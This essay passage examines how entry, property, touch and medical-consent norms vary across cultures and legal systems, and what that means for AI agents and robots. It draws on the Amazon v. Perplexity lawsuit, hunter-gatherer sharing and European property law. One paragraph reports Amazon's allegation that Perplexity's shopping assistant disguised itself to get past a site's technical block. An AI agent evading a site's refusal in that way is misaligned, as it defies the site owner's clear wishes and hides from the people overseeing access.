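A lawsuit in California concerns whether an AI assistant may use a website when its user allows it but the site's owner doesn't. Perplexity, an American AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose built-in assistant can shop for its user. Amazon asked Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site and sued in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon argued that Perplexity's trespass was no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick".

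In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop running its AI shopping bots on Amazon. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, held that once Facebook had told a company to keep out, the company needed Facebook's permission as well as its members' consent to use their accounts. The Ninth Circuit soon put her order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

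The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*) and concluded that the shopper enters Amazon's computers.

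That reasoning let the judges avoid deciding whether a user's permission is enough. They limited their holding to computer-crime law and the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The court refused on 10 September to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

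Amazon has since taken two steps that rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice in which it tells shoppers that an unauthorised agent violates conditions they have agreed to. So a shopper's permission has kept Perplexity's assistant on Amazon's site for now, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to let any agent in, and the shopper may be breaking a contract by sending one.

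The ruling may not protect other agents. Some, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, work on a virtual computer that the AI company provides, so the company's machines do contact the shop's, even though the user has asked for the same task. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that the test should be whose task the agent is carrying out, not where its software runs. An agent carrying out the user's task would have the user's right to enter, but would lose it if its maker used the visit for its own purposes, such as a separate commercial project. Wu acknowledges that the site never sees the user's instruction, but thinks it could look for evidence in the requests its servers receive and in documents disclosed during a lawsuit.

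Wu's test works less well when the site has clearly refused. Amazon alleged that the assistant disguised itself to get past a technical block, but Wu thinks this makes no difference under the hacking statute, because the shopper's own login remained valid. The harmless crossing of the Jacques' field was so expensive because it went ahead after a clear refusal. The comparison is imperfect, since Amazon had invited the shopper in and the Jacques had invited nobody. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if courts enforce every site's stated wishes, people could break the law by visiting a page without researching whether they were allowed to. But he also asks why the law should not back a preference as clear as Amazon's. An agent could respect both parties by identifying itself and telling its user when a site turns it away.

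### What was constant and what varied

The table sorts these cases into the five parts of a boundary norm. The cases come mostly from written law in rich countries and from a few studies of hunter-gatherers, so the middle column shows only what was constant or nearly constant among them.

| Part | Constant or nearly so | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Residents decide who enters their dwelling | On open land, the holder may be whoever possesses it or people tied to it by birth and family. Online, the user and the site may both have a say |
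| Reach | The dwelling has the strongest protection, often with some ground around it | The protected ground may have a fixed width or depend on the house. Other land may be open to walkers or closed to them |
| Crossing acts | Breaking into an occupied home | Walking, camping, hunting, arriving without asking, sending software |
| Waiver | Permission can make an otherwise wrongful entry acceptable | A statute, a custom, an unlocked shop door or a missing sign may be enough. Elsewhere the visitor has to ask, even when the answer is nearly always yes |
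| Remedy | Forced entry into a home is a grave matter | For other entries, anything from a token dollar to heavy punitive damages, or a blocked agent |

The waiver varied the most. An AI that knew only the middle column could stay out of people's homes, but it might turn campers away from Dartmoor or let a visitor to Pintupi country hunt without asking permission.

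## Taking and owning

The Pintupi, who had to ask before hunting on one another's country, were less formal about cooked meat. The leader of one community heard that some close relatives were arriving and hid his meat in a flour drum. When one of them asked whether he had any, he said he had none. The visitor could see that someone had been cooking, so he opened the flour drums lying around until he found the meat, showing no sign of anger. Nicolas Peterson (1997), in a chapter of *Scholar and Sceptic*, retells this story from Fred Myers, who thought neither man had damaged the relationship. The leader had turned his relative down without openly refusing him, and the visitor had shown that he felt close enough to search.

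An AI watching through a camera and knowing only American norms would probably have reported a theft. To see why that would be a mistake, it would need to know what the leader was entitled to keep.

### Demand sharing

Peterson (1993) had already named the practice in *Demand Sharing*, observing that hunter-gatherers prize generosity but that much of their sharing starts with a demand rather than an offer. A demand can test the state of a relationship, press someone to respond, or make them recognise a claim. Waiting for one can be good manners, because an unrequested gift, especially a large one, may seem rude or domineering. Peterson therefore rejects the idea that demanding is simply selfish. People who think it good to meet a demand also have a morality of giving, though it differs from one that admires spontaneous gifts.

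*Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers call the practice "tolerated theft". On this account, someone with more meat than he can eat or store has little reason to defend the surplus, while a hungry neighbour has a strong reason to press for it. That may partly explain why people give way. But "theft" blurs a distinction that some of these people make. In Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, a term for exchange means "to take from one another". Used on its own, it comes close to meaning "steal", but the language has a separate word for theft.

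Stealing is taking something that its holder is entitled to keep. If the people in a camp agree that nobody may keep spare food from someone who asks for it, a person who demands some is not stealing. This is also not stealing under Critch's definition, which depends on expectations, because everyone in the camp expects the demand. An AI could apply his definition there only after learning what the people in the camp expect.

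There are limits on who can demand what. Aboriginal people make demands when past help between them and the other person gives them reason to expect a yes. They can protect savings from their relatives by saying the money is for a particular purpose, such as a car, though relatives will then demand to borrow the car. Peterson found that the eastern Gunwinggu's rules for dividing a kangaroo allotted only about half of the basic cuts, whereas older books describe rules so strict that they would leave nothing to demand. An AI that had learned the Gunwinggu rules perfectly could still have been unsure who should get the rest.

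### What the BaYaka will not give on demand

*Sharing pleasures to share rare things* (Jerome Lewis, 2019) describes the Mbendjele, a BaYaka hunter-gatherer group in the Congo Basin with whom Lewis has worked since 1994. The Mbendjele must give food to anyone who asks, but they closely protect other property. Someone who has a thing that others need is more its guardian than its owner. People who suspect that a neighbour is hiding food will demand it insistently or trick him into revealing it. They mock him for trying to avoid sharing, and face no penalty themselves for taking the food.

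Tools, by contrast, belong to individuals. A named woman owns a basket, cooking pots and a machete, and a named man owns a bag, spear, knife and axe. The owner has first claim on these tools, but other people may ask for them when they aren't in use. Hunters divide meat by detailed rules. When they kill a pig, the one who killed it gets the heart, the men get the liver and kidneys, and a dog that took part gets the lungs. Everyone present shares the rest, and a hunter who breaks these rules can expect to lose his luck.

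The Mbendjele will not give someone the right to hold a spirit-play just because they demand it. A spirit-play is a ritual in which songs and dances draw a particular forest spirit into the camp. Newcomers pay to be initiated, and the right to organise the ritual belongs only to people who founded it, inherited it or bought it. One man who worked for a logging company bought such a right with an anvil and some cash, together worth about four months' wages. People sometimes steal a spirit-play by performing it under a new name and claiming to have created it. When its guardians find out, the conflict is serious and occasionally violent.

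Lewis traces the distinction between what must be shared and what can be owned to Mbendjele beliefs about who made each thing. They believe that Komba, the creator, made the forest and its products for all creatures to share, so nobody can refuse them to others. Songs that come from a person's dreams belong to the dreamer. People apply this distinction exactly. The guardian may charge an initiation fee, but once he has it, everyone present may demand a share, including those who just paid.

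An AI that judged ownership by how expensive or necessary a thing is might be roughly right about the spear but badly wrong about the song. Teaching one clan another clan's ritual from a recording could cause more trouble than handing out a hunter's meat. The idea behind the Mbendjele rule is not unusual, though. Espinoza (2023), in *Contested Universals*, compared twelve societies in ten countries and found that people tend to grant stronger ownership of knowledge when it began as an innovation.

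### A cup of sugar in Namibia

Peterson's later article *On the persistence of sharing* discusses Indigenous Australians who still practise demand sharing long after they stopped living off the land. In Fransfontein, a poor community in north-western Namibia, a cook who runs out of sugar sends a child to another house to say "Give me some sugar", without a please or a thank you. Schnegg (2015), in *Reciprocity on Demand*, asked residents to whom one must give food, and they most often answered, "To everyone." One woman told him that she would feel guilty if she refused someone whose children might be hungry. Her answer suggests that people don't share only to avoid the trouble of defending a surplus, since she would feel guilty even after successfully refusing.

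Over ten days in 2004, Schnegg's team also visited 62 households and asked what they had given and received in the previous day. The team recorded 1,087 transfers, mostly of basics such as milk, sugar, tea and firewood. These figures leave out borrowing, which people call *len* and which mostly involves tools that the borrower must bring back. So even here people distinguish between what they may use up and what they must return.

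People seem to have favoured particular partners rather than giving to everyone alike. Among the pairs of households in the sample that exchanged anything, 44 per cent, or 55 pairs, gave in both directions. Schnegg compared this with 10,000 simulated networks in which each household gave to and received from as many others as in real life, but with partners matched at random. These networks averaged about seven two-way pairs, and none came close to 55. Thirty relationships accounted for half of the transfers within the sample.

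The story of two neighbours shows how this happens without anyone openly keeping accounts. Sarah saw that Olga had slaughtered a goat and demanded some of the meat, and Olga handed a good piece over the fence. Over the next few days Olga ran out of sugar and sent a child to ask Sarah for some. Sarah gave a little the first time, but then said she had none. Olga had seen her cooking for visitors and was sure she was lying. She stopped sending the child and decided it was simplest to refuse Sarah's demands in future.

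People also avoid demands by hiding what they have. Fransfontein's shops wrap even a packet of tea in dark plastic. Some teachers and officials shop in towns up to 150 kilometres away and keep food and soap in locked cupboards. An AI that had learned only the stated norm would expect everyone to give, and would miss how much effort people put into avoiding demands. A delivery robot that carried shopping in a transparent box would expose its customers to the demands they try to avoid.

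### Banana chips in private

In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026), Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues tested what people who share on demand do when nobody is watching. They studied 117 adults from the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania who share food widely. Most earlier experiments of this kind let people give but not take, which is unlike life in a Hadza camp.

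In *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, Dolan (2026) describes how researchers interviewed each participant away from the camp and laid out two photographs, one of the participant and one, face down, of an unidentified campmate. A coin flip decided whether the participant started with eight tokens and the campmate with four, or the other way round. The tokens stood for dried banana chips, a food the Hadza value. Participants could give tokens, take them, or leave the split as it was.

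When participants started ahead, 40.9 per cent gave some tokens away and 30 per cent took more. When they started behind, 58.8 per cent took tokens, according to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026). Many took more than the two needed to make the shares equal. The most common choice, made a little over 21 per cent of the time, was to take everything, according to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*. The overall division came close to real Hadza sharing only when participants started with less.

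In both versions, the participant could divide the twelve tokens in any way, so the possible outcomes were the same. From either starting point, someone who cared only about equality would have finished with six tokens, and someone who cared only about banana chips would have finished with twelve. Since the starting point made a large difference, many participants must have had some other concern. They may have felt a weak respect for whatever each person held at the start, or just been reluctant to disturb it, and the experiment can't show which.

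The results are good evidence that many Hadza have no strong private wish for equal shares, at least of banana chips with an unnamed campmate. They are much weaker evidence about Hadza norms, because the campmate could not ask for anything and no bystander could object. The researchers had also told participants they could take tokens, so taking them crossed no boundary. Stibbard-Hawkes says that in camp people argue, demand shares and even insult those who have too much. He finds that the Hadza expect people to share hunted meat but have different ideas about cash and grain. An AI would conclude that the Hadza have no rule about sharing if it learned only from the private choices, and might conclude that they are unusually selfless if it learned only from how evenly they eat.

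### Finders, makers and users

Sharing practices could differ this much and still rest on common intuitions about what belongs to whom. Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2019), in *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies*, looked for such intuitions in 152 children aged five to seven from four societies. Children worked in pairs at an apparatus, each on their own side, with colours marking whose objects were whose. When the partner was present, most children took their own things and left the partner's alone. In every society some children also did so when the partner was away, but the extent varied considerably between societies. The second result matters more, because ownership has to protect things in the owner's absence, and a child whose partner is present may leave the partner's things alone merely to avoid a quarrel.

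Many psychologists have studied one possible shared rule, that whoever first gets hold of an unowned thing owns it. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), a New York court applied a version of this rule to a fox, awarding it to the man who killed and took it rather than the man who had been chasing it. *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 120 children in Kunming heard about two friends at the seaside, one of whom finds a shell that both want. Children of every age from three to six favoured the finder. When the other friend then made the shell into a whistle, the three-year-olds still favoured the finder, the four-year-olds were split, and the five- and six-year-olds switched to the maker. In a second experiment, the other friend only played with the shell, and the children did not switch.

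Not all children elsewhere follow this pattern of development. Li and colleagues review a study in which Argentine children aged four to eight favoured the finder over the maker. In another, most British four-year-olds gave a sheet of paper to whoever had drawn on it, while Chinese and Japanese children favoured neither side. Kikuyu children in East Africa relied on first possession only from about nine, and German children from about five. One team, which also used stories about finding things, saw no such rule even among five-year-olds in China, the United States, Brazil and Vanuatu. Its result for China contradicts the Kunming result, so some of the apparent differences between countries probably come from how researchers tell the story.

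Adults differ too. Espinoza and Clark Barrett asked adults in an Achuar community in Ecuador and Americans online about hunted game and land. The Americans strongly favoured the first possessor in both cases. The Achuar favoured the first possessor only weakly for game, and for land they gave more weight to who was using it. Espinoza notes that even the West African principle that land belongs to those who came first assigns it to lineages, not individuals. One community and one online sample can't show how widespread a rule is, but they do show that a rule many Americans find obvious isn't obvious to everyone.

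Zhang and Jara-Ettinger (2024) found that American adults disagreed sharply about ownership and did not know that they disagreed. This is awkward for an AI that relies on asking its user who owns what. The user may say with complete confidence that the branch hanging over the fence is hers, and see no reason to mention that the neighbour might disagree.

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer has proposed a model of what people might nonetheless have in common. In *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* (2023), he argues that intuitions such as "that is hers" come from two mental systems working together. One handles competition over resources, which many other species also face, and the other handles cooperation that benefits both sides, such as trade or joint work. His model, which he calls minimalist, explains these intuitions without assuming that people first learn social norms or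 hold an implicit theory of property. The same two systems could still produce different intuitions in people who depend on one another for food and in people who buy their own.

One reply to Boyer is that institutions also shape ownership. Courts, registries and customs settle questions on which people's intuitions differ, and people who grow up with the answers may come to find them natural. The two positions can be combined, since Boyer tries to explain intuitions and the reply concerns who ends up owning something. If both are right, an AI could expect people everywhere to have some sense of "mine" and "hers", but it would have to look up the local answer whenever two people had plausible claims to the same thing.

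### A stolen bicycle

Suppose a thief takes Anna's bicycle and sells it to Ben, who pays a fair price and has no reason to suspect it was stolen. The thief disappears. England, France and Italy all treat the thief as a criminal, but their laws differ on whether Anna or Ben owns the bicycle.

In England the bicycle still belongs to Anna. Under the Sale of Goods Act 1979, a seller generally can't pass on a better right than he has, and a thief has no right to sell. Anna can sue Ben for the bicycle or its value although he has done nothing dishonest, and Ben can try to get his money back from the thief. Under the Limitation Act 1980, her ownership ends six years after his purchase. Until 1995, Ben could have kept the bicycle if he had bought it in good faith in an established open market between sunrise and sunset.

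Under the French Civil Code, someone who possesses a movable thing in good faith usually counts as its owner, but a theft victim has three years from the theft to reclaim it. If Ben bought the bicycle at a market or from a dealer in such goods, Anna must repay him the price to get it back.

Under the Italian Civil Code, Ben becomes the owner as soon as he takes delivery, provided he acted in good faith and the sale would have been valid if the seller had owned the bicycle. Anna can then pursue the thief, but she has no claim to the bicycle. Ben loses this protection if he was grossly careless, for instance by ignoring obvious signs of theft.

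If Anna's AI assistant recognises her stolen bicycle in an advertisement five years after Ben bought it, it should tell her that she can still claim it in England, that she is too late in France, and that in Italy she lost ownership the day Ben took it home. All three countries forbid theft, but that rule doesn't determine which of two innocent people should bear the loss. English law favours owners so that they can rely on keeping what is theirs, and Italian law favours buyers so that they can trade without investigating every seller, both of which are reasonable aims. An AI agent that buys second-hand goods needs to know whether the local law favours owners or buyers, because its user might have to hand over the purchase years later.

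### Lost things

Keeping a lost ring may be theft even if picking it up was not. In Japan, the Lost Property Act requires the finder to return it to the owner or hand it in to the police, or to the staff if it was found somewhere like a shop or a station. An owner who gets the ring back owes the finder a reward of 5 to 20 per cent of its value, or half that if the finder handed it to staff. If nobody claims it within three months, the finder can usually keep it, but this doesn't apply to items that hold personal information, such as phones and identity cards. Finders who wait more than a week before handing something in lose these rights, and keeping lost property is a crime.

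England has no general duty to hand lost property to the police. In *Parker v British Airways Board* (1982), a passenger found a gold bracelet in an airport lounge and gave it to an employee, asking to have it back if nobody claimed it. Nobody did, but the airline sold it. The Court of Appeal awarded the passenger the money because the airline had not shown that it meant to control lost things in the lounge. The court also held that a finder must take reasonable steps to let the true owner know. Under the Theft Act 1968, someone who keeps a lost item is not dishonest if they believe the owner cannot be found by taking reasonable steps.

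A cleaning robot could follow the Japanese rule with almost no judgment, by taking the ring to the right desk the day it found it. In England it would have to judge how hard to search for the owner of a ring. Taking the ring to the front desk would be sensible in both countries. This default works well here because an owner who wants the ring back loses little when the robot is cautious.

### Meat, rituals and bicycles

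The five parts of a boundary norm differ for each kind of thing, even within one society. The first two columns of the table, for example, both describe the Mbendjele.

| Part | Meat in camp | A spirit-play | A stolen bicycle with an innocent buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Everyone present has a claim, and rules assign some parts | Its founder, or someone who inherited or bought the right | The first owner in England, the buyer in Italy |
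| Reach | Nobody may keep a surplus from the others | Covers the right to perform it, but not the fees it brings in | Follows the bicycle for up to six years in England and three in France, and ends at delivery in Italy |
| Crossing acts | Holding meat back, or dividing it wrongly | Performing it under a new name without paying | Taking it from the owner. In England, buying it also infringes her right |
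| Waiver | Unnecessary for one's own share | Initiation or purchase | The owner's consent, which an innocent purchase replaces in Italy |
| Remedy | Mockery and, people believe, bad luck in hunting | A quarrel, sometimes violent | Return or payment in England. In France the owner may first have to repay the buyer |

An AI could safely assume that people in all the places covered here treat some things as belonging to someone, probably including a tool that a person uses every day. A robot that takes nothing without permission would seldom wrong an owner, but it would do worse if its job were to guard things. If a robot in Sarah's house refused sugar to Olga's child, it would be protecting property by English standards, but Sarah would lose her share of the next goat.

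## Touching and treating bodies

The human body seems to be the best case for a rule that doesn't depend on local norms, but an AI that works near people needs to know more than not to injure them. Anyone can see whose body is whose without a fence or a register, and a broken arm hurts in every country. Kant, too, held that people have a right to their own bodies before any public law exists. A care robot also has to decide whether to put a hand on a patient's shoulder, how close to roll to her visitors, and whose signature to wait for before an operation.

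### Where others may touch

People in Japan and Britain draw similar maps of where others may touch them. In *Cross-cultural similarity in relationship-specific social touching*, Suvilehto, Nummenmaa and colleagues (2019) gave participants front and back outlines of a body. Participants coloured in where various relatives, friends, and a male and a female stranger could acceptably touch them in everyday life, and rated their emotional bond with each person from 1 to 10. The researchers excluded people who had doodled or who did not fit the study's definition of Japanese or British, which left maps from 255 people in Japan and 386 in the UK.

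In both Britain and Japan, partners could touch almost any part of the body, close relatives and friends could touch the head and upper torso, and strangers could touch only the hands. Participants coloured a larger area of the body as touchable when they had a stronger bond with the person. Emotional bond explained 8.6 per cent of the variation in the area coloured, the pleasantness of the person's touch explained 11.3 per cent, and country explained only 0.4 per cent. Excluding partners, the Japanese participants coloured slightly more of the body on average (17 per cent) than the British did (15 per cent).

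The figure of 0.4 per cent understates how much a robot would need to learn about each country. It describes the total area, in which differences over particular places partly cancel out, but a robot has to know which particular places it may touch. More Japanese than British participants let female relatives touch their legs and bottoms, which Suvilehto and colleagues think may reflect the part these relatives play in raising children. More British participants let their mothers and female friends touch their heads, and let male strangers touch their hands. Japanese women also allowed men much less contact than they allowed women in the same relationship to them, while Japanese men made little distinction.

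Bond, pleasantness and country together explained about 20 per cent of the variation. Some of the rest is careless colouring, but much of it probably comes from differences between individuals. Groups within a single country also differ. *Touch Avoidance with Close People and Strangers* (Bruno, Lau and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 450 Italians and found that men avoided touching male friends more than women avoided touching female friends, and that sexual orientation and being single also made a difference. Most of these effects were small.

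Countries differ more in how often people touch. For *Affective Interpersonal Touch in Close Relationships*, Sorokowska, Saluja and colleagues (2021) asked 14,478 people in 45 countries whether they had embraced, stroked, kissed or hugged their partner, friends or youngest child in the past week. Sorokowska wrote in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people all over the world touched partners and children most often, and that they hugged friends but seldom stroked or kissed them. The share who had not touched their partner at all was about 2 per cent in Italy, Spain and Mexico, almost 16 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in China.

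These figures describe habits, which are poor evidence of boundaries. A man in China who didn't kiss his wife that week may have been free to do so. An AI that learned from such records could mistake a rare act for a forbidden one.

### How close to stand

In the 1960s the American anthropologist Edward Hall divided the world into contact cultures, such as those of southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries, and noncontact cultures, such as those of northern Europe, North America and Asia. He thought people in contact cultures stand closer together and touch more. If he was right, a robot could choose how close to stand to people by looking up which kind of country it was in.

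*Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) reports data from 8,943 people in 42 countries. Participants saw two human figures on a line marked from 0 to 220 centimetres, imagined being one of them, and marked how close the other could come for a comfortable conversation. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them. Countries differed significantly at all three distances, but their ranking changed with the relationship. A country's average distance for strangers correlated at 0.69 with its average for acquaintances but only 0.38 with its average for close people.

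Temperature predicted some of this variation. For every ten degrees warmer a country was on average, people preferred strangers to be about 8 centimetres closer and close people about 13 centimetres further away. National wealth and favouritism towards one's own group did not reliably predict the variation. A robot therefore could not scale one national setting up or down for each relationship, because people in hot countries tend to prefer being closer to strangers and further from intimates than Hall's single scale would allow.

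The paper's widely usable-looking averages of 135, 92 and 32 centimetres match the constants in its regression equations, so they are probably not plain averages of what people marked. The Croatian results, which Hromatko, Grus and Kolđeraj (2021), in *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?*, used for comparison, give a better idea of the sizes involved:

| Who is approaching | Average preferred distance in Croatia | Standard deviation between people |
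|---|---|---|
| A stranger | 109 cm | 29 cm |
| An acquaintance | 90 cm | 24 cm |
| Someone close | 76 cm | 24 cm |

The average Croatian wants a stranger to stay 33 centimetres further away than someone they are close to. If preferences follow a bell curve, two Croatians picked at random would differ by about 32 centimetres in the distance they want from the same stranger. Individual differences within this one country are therefore about as large as the difference between a stranger and someone close, and several times larger than the effect of a ten-degree difference in temperature. Preferences also change over time. Hromatko and colleagues found that Croatians wanted more distance during the first COVID-19 lockdown than before it.

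In *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*, Iandolo, López de la Nieta and colleagues (2026) found the reverse of the order Hall expected. They tested 305 students in Madrid, Trento and Nagasaki. Each student watched six figures, one of them a robot, approach on a laptop screen and pressed the space bar when a figure came too close. The Spanish students stopped the figures furthest away, at an average of 8.42 units on a scale up to 10.36. The Italians averaged 7.72 and the Japanese 7.34. Individuals again varied a good deal, with standard deviations of 1.31 to 1.60 units. The test statistics imply that in about a quarter of all possible pairs of one Spanish and one Japanese student, the Japanese student kept the figures further away.

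Iandolo and colleagues suggest that people may interpret closeness differently on a screen than in person. Of the students sampled, 70 per cent of the Japanese were men and 69 per cent of the Italians were women, but country still mattered after the researchers allowed for gender. The result suggests that designers of on-screen avatars shouldn't rely on studies of people standing face to face, though it doesn't show that Japanese people stand closer than Spaniards in real life.

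Distance may be the wrong thing to measure. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023) argue in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* that nobody has a fixed amount of personal space. At an airport, most people would rather a stranger leave an empty seat between them than sit right beside them. But a stranger who sits six feet away, facing them across rows of empty seats, is more intrusive than one who sits two seats along and faces the same way they do. People also prefer more room at work than at a party, and more when the other person is in a bad mood.

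In *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances*, Haim-Nachum, Sopp and colleagues (2024) report that people in many countries who were maltreated as children tend to prefer more distance from both friends and strangers. A robot can't see such a history and shouldn't ask about it, but it can see someone lean back. Approaching slowly from the side and stopping when the person retreats would probably work better than relying on a table of national distances. A robot that comes slightly too close can usually correct the mistake by backing away.

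### What counts as battery

English law starts from the rule, seemingly independent of social norms, that any touching of another person, however slight, may be a battery. In *Collins v. Wilcock* (1984), a policewoman wanted to question a woman she suspected of soliciting. When the woman walked away, the officer took hold of her arm without arresting her. The woman scratched the officer and was convicted of assault, but the appeal judges quashed the conviction because the officer had committed a battery by holding her.

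Lord Justice Robert Goff explained that the same law exempts physical contact that is "generally acceptable in the ordinary conduct of daily life", such as jostling in a busy street, seizing a hand in friendship at a party, or tapping someone's shoulder to get their attention. Earlier judges had said that people who go out in public implicitly consent to such contact. Goff preferred to treat it as a general exception, so what is allowed depends more on society than on the individual. A commuter who said she didn't consent to being jostled would probably still have no claim against a passenger who bumped into her.

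American law also uses custom to judge touches, but mainly those that do no physical harm. Under the American Law Institute's 1965 restatement of tort law, a harmless contact is a battery if it offends a reasonable sense of personal dignity. According to the accompanying comment, the contact must be "unwarranted by the social usages prevalent at the time and place".

Contact can be battery even if it doesn't touch the skin. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel* (1967), a club manager in Texas snatched a plate from the hand of Emmit Fisher, a black mathematician in line for a buffet lunch, and shouted that the club would not serve him. A jury awarded Fisher 400 dollars for his humiliation and 500 to punish the defendants. Nobody had touched or hurt his body, but the state's supreme court held that the manager had committed battery because the plate was so closely connected with Fisher. A sensor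 that recorded only contact with skin would not have detected this battery.

People can set stricter limits on touch than custom does by stating them. In *Cohen v. Smith* (1995), a woman about to have a caesarean had told her doctor, who informed the hospital, that her religion forbade men to see or touch her unclothed. She alleged that a male nurse touched her naked body anyway. An Illinois appeals court allowed her to sue for battery, although most patients would not have objected. The American Law Institute's newer restatement similarly covers contact that someone knows will be highly offensive to an unusually sensitive person, with exceptions where avoiding it would be too burdensome. So an AI can follow custom by default for light touches, but not after it has heard the patient object.

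### Who consents to an operation

Critics of boundary rules have objected that a ban on crossings would forbid surgery, and German criminal law does treat surgery as a crossing. In 1894 the country's highest court considered a surgeon who had amputated a seven-year-old girl's foot to treat tuberculosis of the bone, against her father's wishes. The operation succeeded, but the court held that even successful surgery counts as bodily injury unless someone entitled to consent has done so. German courts still follow this approach. The approach comes close to what Critch wants from a boundary rule, because it defines the crossing physically and lets the holder decide whether to open the boundary.

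Custom also affects which injuries a person can consent to. Under the German criminal code, an injury remains unlawful despite consent if it offends good morals. English law permits tattooing, but in *R v BM* (2018) the Court of Appeal held that his customers' consent was no defence for a body modifier who had removed one customer's ear and another's nipple and split a third's tongue. A robot that relied on consent alone would therefore commit a serious crime if a customer asked it to remove an ear and it did so.

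People also disagree about who should make medical decisions. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in the Los Angeles area, 200 from each of four groups:

| Group | Patient should learn of a diagnosis of spreading cancer | Patient should learn that the illness is terminal | Patient should decide about life support |
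|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African Americans | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican Americans | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean Americans | 47% | 35% | 28% |

Many of the Korean and Mexican Americans thought the family should decide instead. The groups differed much more on this than the groups Suvilehto and colleagues compared on touch. Even so, nearly half of the Korean Americans wanted patients to hear the diagnosis, so a hospital AI that told the family instead of the patient in every Korean American's case would often act against the patient's wishes. Blackhall and colleagues advise doctors to ask patients whether they want to receive information and make decisions themselves or leave this to their families. It is probably best to ask before the tests, because asking afterward can reveal that the news is bad.

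A patient who asks her family to decide about her treatment still controls the boundary, since she has let them speak for her. The family controls it only if its decision counts without her agreement. A 2007 case in Beijing shows the difference. Li Liyun arrived at a hospital heavily pregnant and gravely ill, and her partner refused to sign for a caesarean. Chinese regulations at the time generally required a relative's signature as well as the patient's consent, and the hospital did not operate, and both she and the baby died.

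Under China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, doctors must explain an operation to the patient and get the patient's clear consent. If informing the patient is impossible or "inappropriate", they must inform close relatives and get their consent instead. The word "inappropriate" leaves room for the common practice of telling relatives about a cancer first. An AI that translates for a Chinese doctor could therefore break a confidence by translating everything where the patient can hear.

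South Korea has regulated family decisions about life support for dying patients since 2018. If a patient can no longer speak and left no written instructions, two relatives can serve as witnesses to the patient's own decision by giving matching accounts of what the patient wanted, which two doctors must confirm. If nobody knows what the patient wanted, the spouse, parents and adult children can make the decision themselves and stop treatment if they all agree.

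European countries also follow different models. In England, a husband can't consent to surgery for his unconscious wife unless she or a court has given him that power. Doctors consult him and then act in her best interests. In Germany, spouses have been able to make health decisions for each other in such emergencies since 2023, for up to six months. The rule "get consent" doesn't specify whether a hospital robot should wait for the husband's signature.

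### Children's bodies

Young children can't give or refuse permission for most of what adults do to them, so parents have to decide. Societies differ over what parents may decide and until what age. In the study by Iandolo and colleagues, 92.5 per cent of the Japanese students said they had bathed with their parents as children, compared with about 36 per cent of the Spanish and Italian students. The Japanese students said they stopped at about five and a half, on average. A home-monitoring system trained only on Italian habits might report an ordinary bath in Nagasaki as suspicious.

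Courts and parliaments disagree about more lasting changes to children's bodies. In 2010 a doctor in Cologne circumcised a four-year-old boy at the request of his Muslim parents. The boy needed hospital treatment for bleeding two days later, and prosecutors charged the doctor. In May 2012 the regional court found that he had operated competently, but held that the circumcision was still a bodily injury that the parents' consent did not justify. The judges gave more weight to the boy's bodily integrity and his interest in choosing his own religion later. They acquitted the doctor because the law had been so unclear that he could not have known he was breaking it.

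Jewish and Muslim organisations protested, and in December 2012 the German parliament passed a statute that lets parents consent to the circumcision of a son too young to decide for himself. The operation must meet medical standards, and parents can't consent if it would endanger the child's welfare. During a boy's first six months, a trained person chosen by a religious community may perform the circumcision instead of a doctor.

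The court and parliament agreed that circumcision crosses the boy's boundary and that he can't consent to it himself, but they disagreed about whether his parents could consent for him. Waiting until a boy is old enough to decide would protect his choice, but it would stop Jewish parents from circumcising their son on the eighth day, as their religion requires. Physical facts about the boy's body can't settle this disagreement, so a norm-independent rule would have to include a view about parents' authority.

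Physical punishment shows how quickly the limits of that authority can change. In 1979 Sweden became the first country to ban all corporal punishment of children, including by parents at home. Thailand became the 68th in March 2025, according to the campaign End Corporal Punishment. That is still only about a third of the world's states. The World Health Organization estimated in 2025 that 1.2 billion children experience corporal punishment at home each year.

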